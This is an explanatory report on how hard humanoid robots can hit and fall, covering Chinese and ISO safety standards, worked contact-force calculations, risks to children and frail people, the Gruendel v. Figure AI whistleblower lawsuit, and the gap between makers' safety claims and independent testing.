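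China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. The Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) says they recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. Their performance requirements include updating readings of the robot's posture and joints at least 200 times a second and grasping rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time.

A robot moving at the recommended speed could still exceed ISO's contact limits. If a 65-kilogram robot walked into someone at 0.5 metres per second as one rigid block, the contact model gives a force of about 390 newtons on a chest that is free to recoil, above the limit of 280. A real humanoid's joints would give way somewhat, which could lower the force, but the size of any reduction has to be measured.

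Another new international standard sets tests for walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles (Jin, 2026, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*). A robot that does well on them should fall less often, but a good result would not reduce the force of a fall.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety and fewer dealt with standards, which lag behind the technology.

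### Limits for children and frail people

For robots outside industry, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots but has no table of contact limits by body region, so manufacturers have to justify their own limits in the risk assessment. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more broadly. If the revised edition included a table of limits for everyone in a home, it would need data that the adult pain studies cannot supply.

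A child's height alone changes which contacts are likely. A robot working at a kitchen worktop 90 centimetres high may be level with an adult's hands and a four-year-old's face. It would then have to keep to the speed limit for contact with the face, which is much lower than the limit for hands.

Changing only the body mass in the contact model from an adult's to a child's raises the permitted speed, because a lighter head recoils more easily. If a child's head has an effective mass of 3 kilograms instead of the 4.4 that ISO gives an adult's, the same 65-newton limit raises the Panda's permitted speed from 0.15 to 0.17 metres per second. A child's limit should presumably be lower, but the adult data cannot show how much lower, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve pain-threshold tests on children.

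A limit based on pain may not protect a frail person from falling. Suppose someone weighing 60 kilograms stands still while a robot pushes steadily backwards on their chest, 1.2 metres above the floor. If their centre of mass is 10 centimetres in front of their heels, they start to tip when the push exceeds:

60 × 9.81 × 0.10 / 1.2 ≈ 49 N

The quasi-static limit for the chest is 140 newtons. A healthy adult pushed with that force would step back, but a person who uses a walking frame might fall and break a hip even though the robot stayed within the limit.

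Adjusting the limit to each resident would be difficult too, because even one person's pain threshold changes over time, as DGUV's *Pain threshold map* notes. A very low limit for everyone would leave a home robot too weak to be useful. Lifting a 10-kilogram laundry basket takes about 98 newtons, twice the push that would tip the person in the example. The robot would therefore need separate limits for lifting things and for touching people, and a reliable way to tell which it was doing.

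### Gruendel v. Figure AI

A lawsuit against Figure, the maker of the Helix controller, concerns how hard a humanoid can hit. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

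The main allegation about force comes from impact tests that Gruendel says he ran on the Figure 02 robot in July 2025. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, which says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and generated force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". The complaint presents this as a measurement. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that Gruendel also estimated the force to be more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull.

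"Twenty times" is hard to convert into newtons without knowing which threshold Gruendel used. It would be 1,300 newtons if the threshold was ISO's limit for the face, and 8,800 if it was the transient limit for the thigh. The measured force also depends on whether the instrument was fixed or could recoil.

The complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and allegedly leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Gruendel says that Figure had no formal system for reporting such incidents, that it largely abandoned work on an emergency stop, and that someone removed a safety feature because of how it looked.

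Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says that Figure gave him a $10,000 raise the day after the impact tests and cited a "change in direction" when it dismissed him on 2 September.

No court had tried any of the claims by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), so the force figures and the account of the refrigerator are still allegations.

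A verdict might not settle how hard the robot can hit. One of the laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, according to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the French law firm DDG. Another presumes retaliation if an employee is dismissed within 90 days of making a safety complaint, unless the employer can rebut that presumption. Gruendel could therefore win without proving his force estimates. Figure could also win by showing that it had other reasons to dismiss him, even if the estimates were right.

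### What the makers say and what outsiders have tested

Some makers try to design their robots' bodies to reduce contact force. 1X describes its home robot NEO as a 30-kilogram machine with tendon-driven joints and a soft polymer body. Figure covers its newer robot, Figure 03, with soft materials and washable textiles.

Low-inertia drives reduce the force of an arm's initial impact. A gearbox with a ratio of N multiplies the motor's inertia at the joint by N². With a ratio of 100, a rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg m² adds 1 kg m² at the joint, which acts like 4 kilograms at the end of a half-metre forearm. With a ratio of 10, the same rotor adds only 0.04 kilograms, but the motor has to produce ten times the torque for the arm to push equally hard.

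These features help little in a fall. A 30-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres releases about 265 joules, while air-filled pads like those tested on industrial arms can store less than half a joule each. Low weight helps most, because the energy of a fall is proportional to the robot's total mass.

Other protections depend on electronics and distance. In 2025, Agility Robotics listed Digit's safety controller, an emergency stop on the robot and another on a wireless handset, and said these showed a path for Digit and people to "one day work side by side". Agility's Melonee Wise said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that "there are zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots." At the trade show where she spoke, Digit worked in a confined area. Agility now promotes Digit 5 for cooperatively safe work, but its method still includes having the robot stop or sit down when people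 come near.

Makers of humanoids cite outside checks, but these do not certify the robots for contact with people. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* says a recent audit included on-site checks for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. This is more relevant than a demonstration video, but a buyer who knows only that an audit took place does not know how hard the robot hits or what happens when it falls.

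NVIDIA says TÜV Rheinland's inspection of its robot safety platform builds on an earlier inspection of the underlying chip by TÜV SÜD, another German inspection company, under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. These inspections can show that a computer handles faults properly, but not that a particular robot will stay upright when that computer commands it to stop.

Figure reported that its robots completed 237 of 420 household trials (about 56%) in 30 homes they had not trained in. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that nobody has independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations. The completion rate also doesn't measure safety, since a robot can hit someone while putting away a plate and still complete the task.

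An independent laboratory could measure contact from a humanoid's arms with the same spring-loaded instruments that integrators use for robot arms that are bolted in place. To assess falls, the laboratory would also have to push the robot, cut its power mid-step and measure the effect of its fall on something like a crash-test dummy, including a child-sized one.
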